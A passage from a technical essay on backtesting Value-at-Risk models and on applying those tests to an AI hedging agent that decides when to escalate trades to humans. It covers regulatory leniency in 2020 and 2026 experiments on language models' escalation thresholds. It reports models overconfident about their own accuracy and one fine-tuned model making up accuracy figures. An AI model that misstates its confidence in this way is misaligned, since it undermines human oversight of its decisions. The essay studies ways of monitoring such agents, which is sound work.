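Clustering matters even when the total number of exceptions is right. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) point out in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* that large losses in quick succession are more likely to bankrupt an institution than the same losses spread over years. Christoffersen (1998) had therefore proposed, in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, testing the order of the exceptions as well as their number.

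The independence test asks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. Write 1 for a day with an exception and 0 for a day without, and count the transitions from each day to the next. T₀₁, for example, is the number of times that a 0 is followed by a 1. These counts give three rates:

- π₀₁ = T₀₁/(T₀₀ + T₀₁), the exception rate after a day without an exception
- π₁₁ = T₁₁/(T₁₀ + T₁₁), the exception rate after a day with one
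- π = (T₀₁ + T₁₁)/(T₀₀ + T₀₁ + T₁₀ + T₁₁), the overall rate.

If exceptions are independent, π₀₁ and π₁₁ should both be close to π. The test compares how well the separate rates and the single rate explain the data:

ln L₂ = T₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + T₀₁ ln π₀₁ + T₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + T₁₁ ln π₁₁

ln L₁ = (T₀₀ + T₁₀) ln(1 − π) + (T₀₁ + T₁₁) ln π

LR(independence) = 2 × (ln L₂ − ln L₁).

The critical value is again 3.84. The conditional coverage test adds this statistic to Kupiec's, so it checks both the number and the order of the exceptions. Its critical value is 5.99.

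In an example of 101 days, which give 100 transitions, exceptions fall on days 61, 62 and 63. One transition leads into the cluster, two are within it and one leads out, so T₀₁ = 1, T₁₁ = 2, T₁₀ = 1 and T₀₀ = 96. The exception rate is 1/97, or about 1%, after an ordinary day and 2/3 after an exception. The log-likelihoods are ln L₂ = −7.48 and ln L₁ = −13.47, and the independence statistic is 12.0. The table compares this sequence with one that has exceptions on days 20, 50 and 80.

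| | Exceptions on days 61, 62 and 63 | Exceptions on days 20, 50 and 80 | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec's LR (number) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.84 |
| Independence LR (order) | 12.0 | 0.2 | 3.84 |
| Conditional coverage LR (both) | 14.6 | 2.8 | 5.99 |

Both sequences pass Kupiec's test, but only the clustered one fails the other two tests. When O'Brien and Szerszen tested the five banks over the whole period, all five failed the independence test.

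### Clusters that the independence test misses

The test compares only neighbouring days. If the exceptions in the example fell on days 61, 63 and 65, the transition counts would be the same as for days 20, 50 and 80, and the sequence would pass. Christoffersen and Pelletier suggested measuring the number of days between exceptions instead. If a 99% VaR model is accurate, the average gap is 100 days, and the chance of an exception does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Too many very short and very long gaps suggest clustering, even if no two exceptions are adjacent.

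Suppose the agent with ten exceptions in 1,000 decisions makes one decision a day, its six crisis exceptions fall at random among the 100 crisis days, and its calm exceptions are far apart. The independence test then rejects independence only if at least two exceptions come the day after another exception. The chance of this is about 3%, so the agent would almost certainly pass Kupiec's test, the independence test and the conditional coverage test, despite a 6% exception rate in the crisis.

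Similarly, Bank 2's exceptions during the crisis were so frequent, one day in ten, that they no longer looked clustered, and the independence test gave a p-value of 0.63. Kupiec's test on the same days rejected the model overwhelmingly. So the independence test can't replace a separate exception count for each regime.

### Does one missed escalation lead to another?

A bank can't observe missed escalations directly, so it would have to run these tests on the agent's exceptions. A high π₁₁ would suggest that the agent keeps making the same mistake. If it underestimates volatility on Monday because its data are old, it will probably do so on Tuesday too. The bank could then require the agent to escalate after each exception until someone has checked its risk estimates.

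Escalation complicates the test because it leaves gaps in the record. If the agent has an exception on Monday and escalates on Tuesday, there is no solo decision on Tuesday to count. An agent that becomes more careful after a loss therefore removes transitions the test needs, and T₁₁ may be zero because the agent behaved well or because the bank never saw what it would have done. The bank can fill some of the gaps with the shadow outcomes of the decisions the agent escalated, or it can count transitions from each solo decision to the next, however many days apart they are.

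The other complication is that an agent's risk is meant to vary. If the risk is 0.2% in a calm month and 1% in a turbulent one, exceptions will be five times as frequent in the turbulent month even if all the agent's probabilities are correct. With enough data, Christoffersen's test would reject this agent for clustering. The bank should instead test whether the differences between outcomes and stated risks cluster.

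### The dynamic quantile test

Engle and Manganelli (1999), in *CAViaR*, proposed a broader test. If a VaR forecast uses all the available information, nothing known the day before should help to predict an exception. For each day they define a "hit" as 1 minus the promised rate if there is an exception, and as minus the promised rate otherwise. At 99% VaR, a hit is 0.99 on an exception day and −0.01 on any other day, so it averages zero if the rate is right. The dynamic quantile test regresses the hits on a constant, on earlier hits, on the VaR forecast and on any other variable known in advance, such as recent volatility. In a good model, all the coefficients should be near zero. The statistic is

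DQ = δ′X′Xδ / [p × (1 − p)],

where X holds the explanatory variables, δ the estimated coefficients and p the promised exception rate. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each variable, counting the constant.

In the example of the 1,000 decisions, suppose the bank sets a flag each evening according to whether volatility is high, and the flag happens to be on for exactly the 100 crisis decisions. With a constant and this flag as the only variables, the formula reduces to the number of decisions in each group times the square of the group's average hit:

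DQ = [900 × (0.0044 − 0.01)² + 100 × (0.06 − 0.01)²] / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 28.

The critical value for two variables is 5.99, so the test clearly rejects an agent that would almost certainly have passed Christoffersen's tests. With the constant alone, the statistic would have been zero. The flag must depend only on information available that evening, whereas O'Brien and Szerszen dated the crisis in hindsight.

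Engle and Manganelli also show that even perfectly independent exceptions are weak evidence that a model works. A model could ignore the market and report an extremely high VaR on a random 99% of days and an extremely low one on the rest. It would have exceptions on 1% of days, in no pattern, and pass both the count and the independence test. But anyone who saw the forecast would know whether an exception was coming. The equivalent agent would carry out trivial hedges 99% of the time and reckless ones 1% of the time, at random. Adding the size of each position to the regression would expose it.

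The 2004 version of *CAViaR* gives a less contrived example, a simple rule that raises the VaR after each exception and otherwise lowers it slightly. Over 500 days of S&P 500 returns, the rule had an exception rate of 1.2%, close to the 1% target, but the dynamic quantile test rejected it with a p-value of 0.0035. Engle and Manganelli concluded that counting exceptions alone "may be a very unsatisfactory way" to judge a VaR model.

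For an agent, the hit becomes the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated risk. Suppose the agent had stated a risk of 0.4% for each calm decision and 1% for each crisis decision. The expected number of exceptions would then be 3.6 in the calm market and one in the crisis, but the agent had four and six. The total of ten is suspicious, because the probability of at least that many when 4.6 are expected is about 2%. With the volatility flag, the bank can also see that nearly all the excess arose when volatility was high, so it knows what to repair.

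Besides volatility, the bank could test whether the cost of trading, the age of the agent's data, or warnings from its own staff predict exceptions. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS analysts were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while the bank's trading teams were asking for higher risk limits. If such warnings predict an agent's exceptions, the agent is failing to use information that should have led it to escalate.

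### Too few exceptions to be sure

All these tests depend much more on the number of exceptions than on the number of days. With three exceptions in a year, the result of the independence test depends on whether two of them fall on consecutive days. Suppose an exception raises the risk of another the next day from 1% to 20%, which would be a serious fault. If exceptions start on three separate occasions, there is still a 51% chance (0.8³) that none is followed by another the next day, in which case the test misses the fault.

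Testing the crisis separately helps only when the failure is large. With 100 crisis decisions, Kupiec's test rejects an agent that has four or more exceptions. If the agent's true exception rate in the crisis were 3% rather than 1%, it would reach four only about 35% of the time, so the bank would usually miss the higher rate.

Small samples also make the usual critical values unreliable. The large-sample formula gives a DQ statistic of 28 a chance of less than one in a million, but six exceptions in 100 decisions are far more likely than that. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, avoid this problem by simulating many random sequences with the correct exception rate, calculating the statistic for each, and counting how often it is at least as large as the observed one. A bank could do the same with its agent's stated risks.

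Berkowitz and colleagues also compared the tests on simulated data modelled on the results of four trading businesses at a large international bank. The dynamic quantile test detected faulty models best overall, and tests based on the gaps between exceptions did well in many cases. This is a reason to prefer the dynamic quantile test for an agent, but a bank should choose the explanatory variables in advance, because with only ten exceptions, someone who tries enough variables will find one that seems to predict them.

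### Calibrated forecasts that are still poor

A forecast can pass a calibration test because it contains little information. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, describe backtests by the information on which they condition. Kupiec's test uses none, Christoffersen's uses earlier exceptions, and another common test asks whether outcomes match the forecast at each level of the forecast itself. They then split a forecast's average error score, where lower is better, into three parts:

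score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if a regression corrected the forecasts' systematic errors. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate dangerous days from safe ones. Uncertainty is the same for every forecaster.

Dimitriadis and Puke applied this to 99% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. Historical simulation over 250 days passed the calibration test (p = 0.32), although it had the worst score of the three models (5.11). The model with the best score (4.02), which uses price movements within each day, failed the test (p = 0.003), even though its discrimination was more than three times that of historical simulation (1.83 against 0.54). A regulator relying on the calibration test alone would have approved historical simulation, which was the slowest of the three to respond to a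 crisis.

Escalation depends on discrimination even more than VaR does. An agent that states a 0.5% risk for every decision may be right on average, but it would never escalate anything. It is easier to fix an agent that ranks its decisions correctly but understates every risk, because the bank can correct the stated probabilities or raise the threshold. A bank comparing two agents should score their stated risks as well as test their calibration. Otherwise, it may reject the agent that is better at identifying risky decisions.

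## March 2020: exceptions that regulators excused

US banks had an unprecedented 207 VaR exceptions in the first quarter of 2020. Regulators disregarded most of them because of the emergency, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. A bank whose AI agent had lost money that quarter would have a weaker case for the same leniency, because an agent that cannot forecast the market can still hand its decisions to a human.

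### Fifty-seven exceptions at nine banks

Abboud, Anderson and colleagues studied these exceptions for the Federal Reserve in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021), using confidential data from the banks. The nine systemically important banks in their sample had 57 exceptions in the quarter, an average of 6.3 each. With an accurate 99% VaR, a bank would average about 0.6 exceptions over the quarter's 62 trading days.

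| Business line | Exceptions it contributed to | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 50 | $2.3 billion |
| Interest rates | 32 | $1.7 billion |
| Shares | 20 | $0.9 billion |
| Other (currencies, commodities, securitisations) | 25 | $1.3 billion |

The rows add up to more than 57 because several business lines often lost money on the same day. The first exceptions came in the week of 24 February, mostly from shares, while those in the following week came only from interest rates and credit. An agent that measured risk only by the share market would have missed the largest source of losses.

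To show how unusual the market was, Abboud and colleagues compared the worst daily moves of early 2020 with 99th-percentile daily moves in 2007–2009. The VIX rose by 24.9 points on 16 March 2020, against 7.0 points in the earlier crisis. The S&P 500's worst fall was 12%, against 6%. The extra yield that investors demanded on five-year municipal bonds jumped by 0.52 percentage points in a day, against 0.14. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it uses the single worst day of 2020 but a level that the market exceeded on seven or eight days in 2007–2009. Some markets, including those for securities backed by credit-card debt and commercial mortgages, were calmer than in the earlier crisis.

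### Would a better model have coped?

Large market moves alone do not excuse a model's exceptions, because another model might have adjusted faster. So Abboud and colleagues tested six simple VaR models over the same quarter, on the S&P 500 and on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds.

| Model | Exceptions, S&P 500 | Exceptions, mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 9 |
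| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 5 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters updated every two weeks | 5 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed in 2019 | 6 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed in 2019, data a week old | 8 | 11 |

The best models had six exceptions on the mixed portfolio, about as many as the average bank had on a far more complicated portfolio. Abboud and colleagues concluded that market conditions caused most of the exceptions and that the banks' models had no serious defects.

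The evidence supports this only in part. According to the note, banks tend to set their VaR cautiously, which probably reduced their exceptions. A bank that starts with an overly high VaR and still has as many exceptions as a GARCH model may be reacting more slowly than the model. The note's evidence that the market's structure changed is that the GARCH coefficient on the latest surprise rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. But the standard error of the later estimate is 0.105, so the increase could be noise. The clearest result in the table is that old data and old parameters, both of which a bank can fix, caused up to five extra exceptions.

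There is also direct evidence that many exceptions were predictable. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a chapter in a book by Lynch, Hasan and Siddique, uses data from individual trading desks. It reports that exceptions in the past ten business days and the level of the VIX both helped to forecast further exceptions, and that past exceptions were a better predictor during the crisis than in 2019.

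### Why regulators stepped in

The US rule multiplied a bank's VaR by 3 if it had up to four exceptions and by 3.5 if it had six. An average bank therefore faced a one-sixth increase in its multiplier, on top of a VaR that was already rising with volatility. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending less and withdrawing from market-making, which means standing ready to buy and sell for clients. That would have deepened the crisis. Economists call a rule procyclical if it tightens in a downturn and makes it worse.

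US regulators first let banks keep the multiplier they had on 31 December 2019 until the end of September 2020. This saved the banks about $3.3 billion in capital, or 9% of what they would otherwise have needed for market risk. Regulators later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March from the backtest. They let the exceptions outside those dates stand because they had inspected them and found that most came from month-end valuation changes or from risks specific to one bank.

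Regulators excused the exceptions under a clause that lets a supervisor set a different multiplier. US regulators deciding whether to use the clause consider whether a "regime shift" has occurred, such as an abnormal change in interest rates, a major political event or a natural disaster, according to Reg Report's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020).

European regulators acted for the same reason. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks offset the extra capital required for new exceptions by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models leave out (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020). The European Central Bank (ECB, 2020), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, announced its own relief on 16 April. It lowered the part of the multiplier that reflects a supervisor's judgement to offset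 the rise in the part that depends on exceptions, according to the law firm Ganado's summary, *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*. The EU then changed the law so that supervisors could leave pandemic exceptions out of the calculation. The PRA cited this change when it ended its scheme on 30 September (*Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020).

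Freezing the multiplier or offsetting the cost spares the bank a penalty but leaves the exceptions in the count. The later US exclusion instead removed 16 trading days from the test, along with every exception on those days, even one caused by week-old data.

A bank testing an agent should keep the exceptions on record and decide separately what to do about them. It may have good reason to delay the penalty, because raising the escalation threshold of 20 agents in the middle of a crisis would make all of them send more decisions to reviewers who were already overloaded. But if the bank deleted the crisis from the record, it would lose its few observations of how the agents behave in a panic.

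### Sorting exceptions by cause

The Basel Committee's 1996 framework lists seven possible causes of an exception, and each has a counterpart for the hedging agent. Whether a counterpart counts as a missed escalation depends on the information available at the time.

| Cause of the exception | Counterpart for an agent | Missed escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's systems record positions wrongly | The agent works from an incomplete list of the desk's holdings | Yes, if the true holdings made the risk too high |
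| Someone miscalculates volatility or correlation | The agent makes an arithmetic error or uses old prices | Yes, if the correct figure was above the 1% limit |
| The model is too coarse for some instruments | The agent treats corporate bonds like government bonds | Yes, if a finer estimate was feasible and above the limit |
| Chance | A hedge with a true risk of 0.2% fails | No |
| Volatility is higher than the model predicted | The agent relies on prices from a calm market | Only if there was a warning |
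| Markets do not move together as expected | The agent hedges shares with government bonds, and both fall | Only if there was a warning |
| Positions change during the day | A trader alters the agent's hedge at noon | No |

The Committee treats the first two causes as the most serious, warranting a higher multiplier and possibly a thorough review of the model. Every model is somewhat coarse, so the third cause leads to a penalty if a bank's model is coarser than those of other banks. The Committee is lenient about unexpected volatility and correlations, since any model fitted to past prices will sometimes fail in this way.

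Supervisors can be lenient even in the red zone. If a regime shift produces ten exceptions in a short time, they share a cause, and the supervisor might simply require the bank to update its model as quickly as it can. The Committee says this should happen "only under the most extraordinary circumstances".

The list does not cover an agent that reports a risk above the limit but still acts without escalating to a human, because the list was written for VaR models, which only produce forecasts. The bank would need to record this failure as a separate cause, which no market conditions would excuse.

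Sorting the exceptions by cause requires a timestamped log of the data the agent received and the risk it reported. Without that log, reviewers may be tempted to attribute every exception in a bad month to the market.

### When an excuse is fair

It seems fair to excuse an exception if no feasible model could have avoided it. Blaming a bank for failing to predict a pandemic would not improve its model, and an agent's developers can't learn much from such a loss either.

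But an agent has more feasible alternatives. A VaR model has to produce a number every day, so Abboud and colleagues were right to compare the banks' models with others that also had to produce one. An agent can escalate to a human instead of relying on its number. To do that, it only needs to recognize that its estimates have become unreliable, which in March 2020 was much easier than predicting how far prices would fall the next day.

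The argument that ten exceptions with one cause should count as a single failure is also weaker for an agent than for a bank. A bank may need weeks to revise its VaR model and get it approved, whereas an agent can escalate the morning after the first exception. That exception is a warning, so each further one is harder to excuse.

Escalating in a crisis helps only if people do better than the agent would. Abboud and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they can. At eight of the largest banks, positions held overnight lost heavily in March 2020, but gains on new positions taken during the day more than offset those losses. However, trading volume surged at the same time, and much of the profit may have been ordinary market-making income. The evidence does not show that a trader reviewing a proposed hedge would have chosen a better one.

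### Comparing the agent with a simple rule

To make the test of fairness concrete, the bank can use a reference rule, a simple instruction written in advance that uses only information available at the time, such as "escalate every decision while volatility is at least twice its average over the past year". The bank then compares what the agent did with what would have happened under the rule. If the agent carried out a decision that the rule would have sent to a human, and breached its limit, the agent is probably at fault. If the rule would also have let the agent act alone, both may have failed because of the shock.

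Suppose that in a turbulent year the hedging agent escalates on 30 of 250 days and has eight exceptions on the other 220. The rule would also have required 30 escalations, but some of them on different days.

| | Rule requires escalation | Rule allows solo action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 10 days | 20 days |
| Agent acted alone | 20 days, 6 exceptions | 200 days, 2 exceptions |

The two exceptions in the bottom right-hand cell might be excused, but not the six to the left, because a one-line rule would have sent those six decisions to a trader.

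The bank also has to check the 20 days on which the agent escalated but the rule would not have required it. If the shadow outcomes show one breach on those days, the agent would have had 2 + 1 = 3 exceptions under the rule instead of eight, with the same number of reviews. On the cost scale used earlier, where a review counts as 1 and a wrong action as 100, the agent's total for the year was 830, and the total under the rule would have been 330.

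Even so, the evidence is weaker than these totals suggest, because the agent and the rule differ on only seven exceptions, six against the agent and one against the rule. If the two were equally good and the days independent, a split at least this bad for the agent would occur by chance 6.25% of the time (8/128). The real uncertainty is greater, since all six of the agent's extra exceptions may come from the same two weeks. A bank would want to see the same pattern in a second crisis, or across several agents with different portfolios, before relying on the result.

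For March 2020, the VIX can serve as the measure of volatility. It averaged about 15 in 2019 and closed at 39 on 27 February 2020, its first close in the crash at more than double its average for the previous year. Under the rule, an agent would have begun escalating everything on 28 February, a week before the excused window opened on 6 March. The rule would not have prevented exceptions earlier that week, when the shock was new. An agent's exceptions in those first days are therefore the easiest to excuse, whereas the regulators excused exceptions between 6 and 27 March, after the agent would have had a clear warning.

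A reference rule is meant for comparison and may be a poor way to run a trading desk. This one would have sent every decision, even trivial ones, to a human for weeks, so an agent that escalated selectively might have done better with fewer escalations. An agent that does worse than the rule with a similar number of escalations is hard to justify.

The result of the backtest can also depend on which rule the agent is compared with. In the Federal Reserve's comparison, a bank with nine exceptions compares poorly with the best GARCH model, which had six, but well with the worst, which had 11. An agent's developers would have an incentive to choose a weak rule, while a critic who already knows when the market fell can always find one that would have escalated the day before. The bank should therefore choose the rule before the test period starts.

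One rule will not cover every kind of shock. A rule that escalates when volatility doubles from its recent average may miss a slow rise over a year, because the average rises too. A volatility rule can also miss a change in correlations, such as when government bonds stop protecting a portfolio of shares. The bank could add a second rule for correlations, but each additional rule causes more escalations, so it should compare the agent with the rules at the same escalation rate.

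### Exceptions from 2022 to 2026

After the crash, US banks had no more than seven exceptions in any quarter until late 2021. From then until early 2023, they had 10 to 30 a quarter, as inflation, rising interest rates and the war in Ukraine unsettled markets. These figures come from Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, which covers about three dozen banks.

With accurate 99% VaR models, 34 banks would have about 21 exceptions in a normal quarter (34 banks × 62 trading days × 1%). The peak of 30, in the second quarter of 2022, was only moderately above that, while a count of seven or fewer suggests that VaR was too high. The first quarter of 2020 had about ten times the expected number.

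The distribution of exceptions across banks matters as well as their number. The 30 exceptions in that quarter of 2022 came from 14 banks, so more than half of the banks had none. The banks held different portfolios, and those without Russian assets were less exposed to the war. But a shock that caused no exceptions at most banks is a weaker excuse than one that caused them at nearly all. *Fortunes of VAR*, published by FX Markets, reported that risk managers at European banks with Russian exposures still thought the extra capital was unfair.

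The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 caused the next peak in exceptions, with US banks recording 34 that quarter, the most since early 2020. US regulators give a major political event as one example of a regime shift, but JP Morgan's multiplier still rose to 3.5. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* quoted bankers who called such exceptions a fact of life given the volatility. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reported that the bank's two exceptions that quarter brought its total to six in nine months. Four of the six therefore came before the tariff shock, and regulators would have had to explain those separately even if they had excused the ones in April.

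In Europe, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank each had two exceptions that April, as Risk.net reported in *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Barclays had five over the year, and its model left the green zone for the first time since 2018, according to headlines on Risk.net's *Backtesting* page.

A quarter with few exceptions can still include a severe loss. In the third quarter of 2024, 34 banks had only nine exceptions in total, but one of Goldman Sachs's losses was 258% of its VaR. That was close to the bank's record of 266%, set in early 2020, according to *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic*. A bank deciding which of its agent's exceptions to excuse should examine an isolated loss of this size as closely as a cluster of small ones.

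Exceptions rose again in 2026. Goldman had three in the first quarter, and its multiplier rose above the minimum of 3 for the first time in more than a decade (Walker 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). In the third quarter, exceptions at US banks more than doubled, and both Bank of America and Goldman received higher multipliers (Buttle 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*). These figures end in September, before that autumn's sell-off in technology shares. The banks should report their exceptions for October to December in filings in early 2027.

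## Two 2026 experiments on when AI agents escalate

Researchers can measure how a language model chooses between acting and escalating without waiting for losses. Two papers from 2026 did this, one with records of past human decisions and the other with hospital records. Neither tested a change of market regime, but a bank could adapt both methods to test one.

### The threshold a model applies

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The models had to predict four kinds of decisions that people had already made: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of cases, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a check. A prediction counted as right if it matched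 the human decision.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a "signal", a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. For example, one signal was that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made its prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

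Since every model received the same signals, the researchers could compare how often each one escalated at a given accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to estimate its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases when the signal is 60% accurate and 10% when it is 100% accurate. The line between these points reaches 50% escalation at 80% accuracy, which is the model's implicit threshold.

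| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

In this part of the experiment, nobody told the models what an error would cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% is right under the cost rule if a wrong action costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% is right if it costs about 12 times as much. But a bank that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its agent's threshold by 38 points, even with the same instructions. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold, so the bank would have to measure it again every time it changed models.

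A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even with a perfect signal. These values are rough, because they come from extending the line beyond the data and because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily. The threshold also doesn't show how sharply a model's behaviour changes. A model that followed the cost rule exactly would switch from always escalating to never escalating at the threshold. A model that changes gradually will make both kinds of error, even if its implicit threshold is right.

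### Confidence that is right only on average

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's self-estimated accuracy from how often it escalated without a signal. If the model in the example escalates 30% of cases without a signal, its line gives a self-estimated accuracy of 90%. If its actual accuracy is 78%, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points. The method assumes that the model applies the same threshold with and without a signal. If the missing signal makes the model more cautious, the method will underestimate its confidence.

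The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of a model and a group of similar cases (201 of 304). Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. A model's confidence did not help predict its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but was one of the two models most inclined to escalate.

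On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. An agent's errors in calm and turbulent markets could also offset each other, as errors did in the total exception counts of most of the five US banks.

The experiment provides little evidence about decisions near a 99% threshold. With accuracies of 75% to 80%, the hedging agent should escalate everything. It is harder to know whether the agent would escalate a decision with a 98.5% chance of being right and act on one with a 99.5% chance, as it should.

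### What prompting and training changed

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong action would cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of choices that followed the cost rule.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
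| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The models did best when they were told the costs and given time to reason. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs made almost no difference without longer reasoning. If a bank tries to raise its agent's threshold in a crisis by adding a line to the instructions about the higher cost of errors, that line might have almost no effect on some models.

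Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The training covered cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the data and wording, and in 100% of the film cases, which were not part of its training.

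When the researchers removed the signal, the model's score fell from 100% to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a figure between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because a made-up figure can still lead to the right decision. When an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is usually correct. The estimate matters most when the threshold is close to the made-up figures, and when an error cost four times as much as a review, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

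The training therefore taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own chances, so the source of the signal is critical. Suppose a risk tool built on calm data estimates a 99.5% chance that the hedging agent's trade will stay within the loss limit, when the true figure in a new regime is 97%. An agent that applied the rule perfectly would act alone when it should have escalated. The experiment could not detect this failure because it treated each signal's accuracy as the true probability.

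A bank can at least backtest the risk tool separately. The tool gives a probability for every proposed trade, including those the agent escalates, so the bank can compare all the tool's forecasts with actual and shadow outcomes.

### READY: choosing a rule and testing it on new cases

*READY*, a framework from the AI company Scale AI, starts from the reliability a company needs and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. *READY or Not* applies the method to 16 AI systems that audit hospital records. It has four steps:

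1. Run the agent on a set of cases and record its answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. On half of the cases, find the confidence threshold that meets the target with the least human review. The agent's answer stands if its confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise a human reviews the case.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Test it on the other half. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

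The agent finishes each audit before anyone decides whether to review it, so the researchers could try many thresholds on the same saved answers.

Reliability here means the share of all cases that end correctly, whether the agent or a human settles them. If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and is right on a share a of those, and reviewers are right on a share h of the rest, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

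The study assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time and did not use real ones. Because of this assumption, no rule in the study could exceed 90% reliability.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 cases, created by applying each of 25 audit questions to 30 patients. One question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The AI system can answer yes or no, or defer by saying that the data are missing or the evidence is ambiguous. Three AI models produced the reference answers, and the researchers checked a sample against clinicians' judgements. The best system was right on 76.1% of cases. All 16 systems were more likely to answer yes or no when they should have deferred than to defer when they should have answered yes or no.

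### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy working alone, 72.5% and 72.8%. But to qualify at 76% reliability, Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 needed it for 39.2%.

The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 gave the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. On the held-out cases, Sonnet 5 kept 264 of 375 and was right on about 84% of them, while GPT-5.4 kept 228 and was right on about 78%. Across all 16 systems, this ability to rank answers had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12).

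The gap in review rates depends on the reliability target. At 80%, the two systems needed 41.6% and 59.2% of cases reviewed. At 71%, both needed about 12%, but GPT-5.4 failed the held-out test. When the researchers also counted correct answers as failures if the system had taken a prohibited shortcut, the gap at the 76% target narrowed, with review rates of 41.6% and 46.9%.

Two other results show why the held-out test and the review rate both matter. GLM-5.2's rule sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached 76.2% on the held-out cases, just above the target. But its lower bound was 72.5%, so it failed, and it would have failed even with perfect reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and the only rule that met the target sent every case to a human. It qualified without deciding any cases itself, like the hedging agent that escalates all 250 decisions.

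The researchers chose each threshold so that its result on the first half of the cases exceeded the target by five percentage points. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way passed the held-out test, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin. A threshold that barely meets its target on past data will often fail on new data, even when both come from the same source.

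A cruder rule did about as well. It sent every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer to a human, whatever the stated confidence, along with the least confident yes and no answers. It needed humans to review 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the rule based on confidence alone. It worked because these systems were right on only 49% of their "missing data" and "ambiguous" answers, compared with 76% of their yes and no answers. If that pattern changed, the cruder rule would still send the same types of answer to review.

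### Rerunning both experiments by regime

*READY or Not* assumes that all cases come independently from one fixed population. It splits them at random, so both halves contain the same mix of easy and hard cases. The paper acknowledges that its results may not hold if that mix changes, and leaves monitoring for such changes to future work.

To test a change of regime, a bank could instead split its cases by date, choose the threshold on calm months and test it unchanged on turbulent ones. Suppose that in calm markets the agent keeps 80% of its cases, and that the agent and the reviewers are each right on 90% of the cases they decide. Reliability is then 90%. The table shows how the same threshold might perform in a crisis.

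| Crisis | Cases the agent keeps | Agent right on these | Reviewers right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's confidence does not fall | 80% | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| Its confidence falls | 40% | 85% | 90% | 88% |
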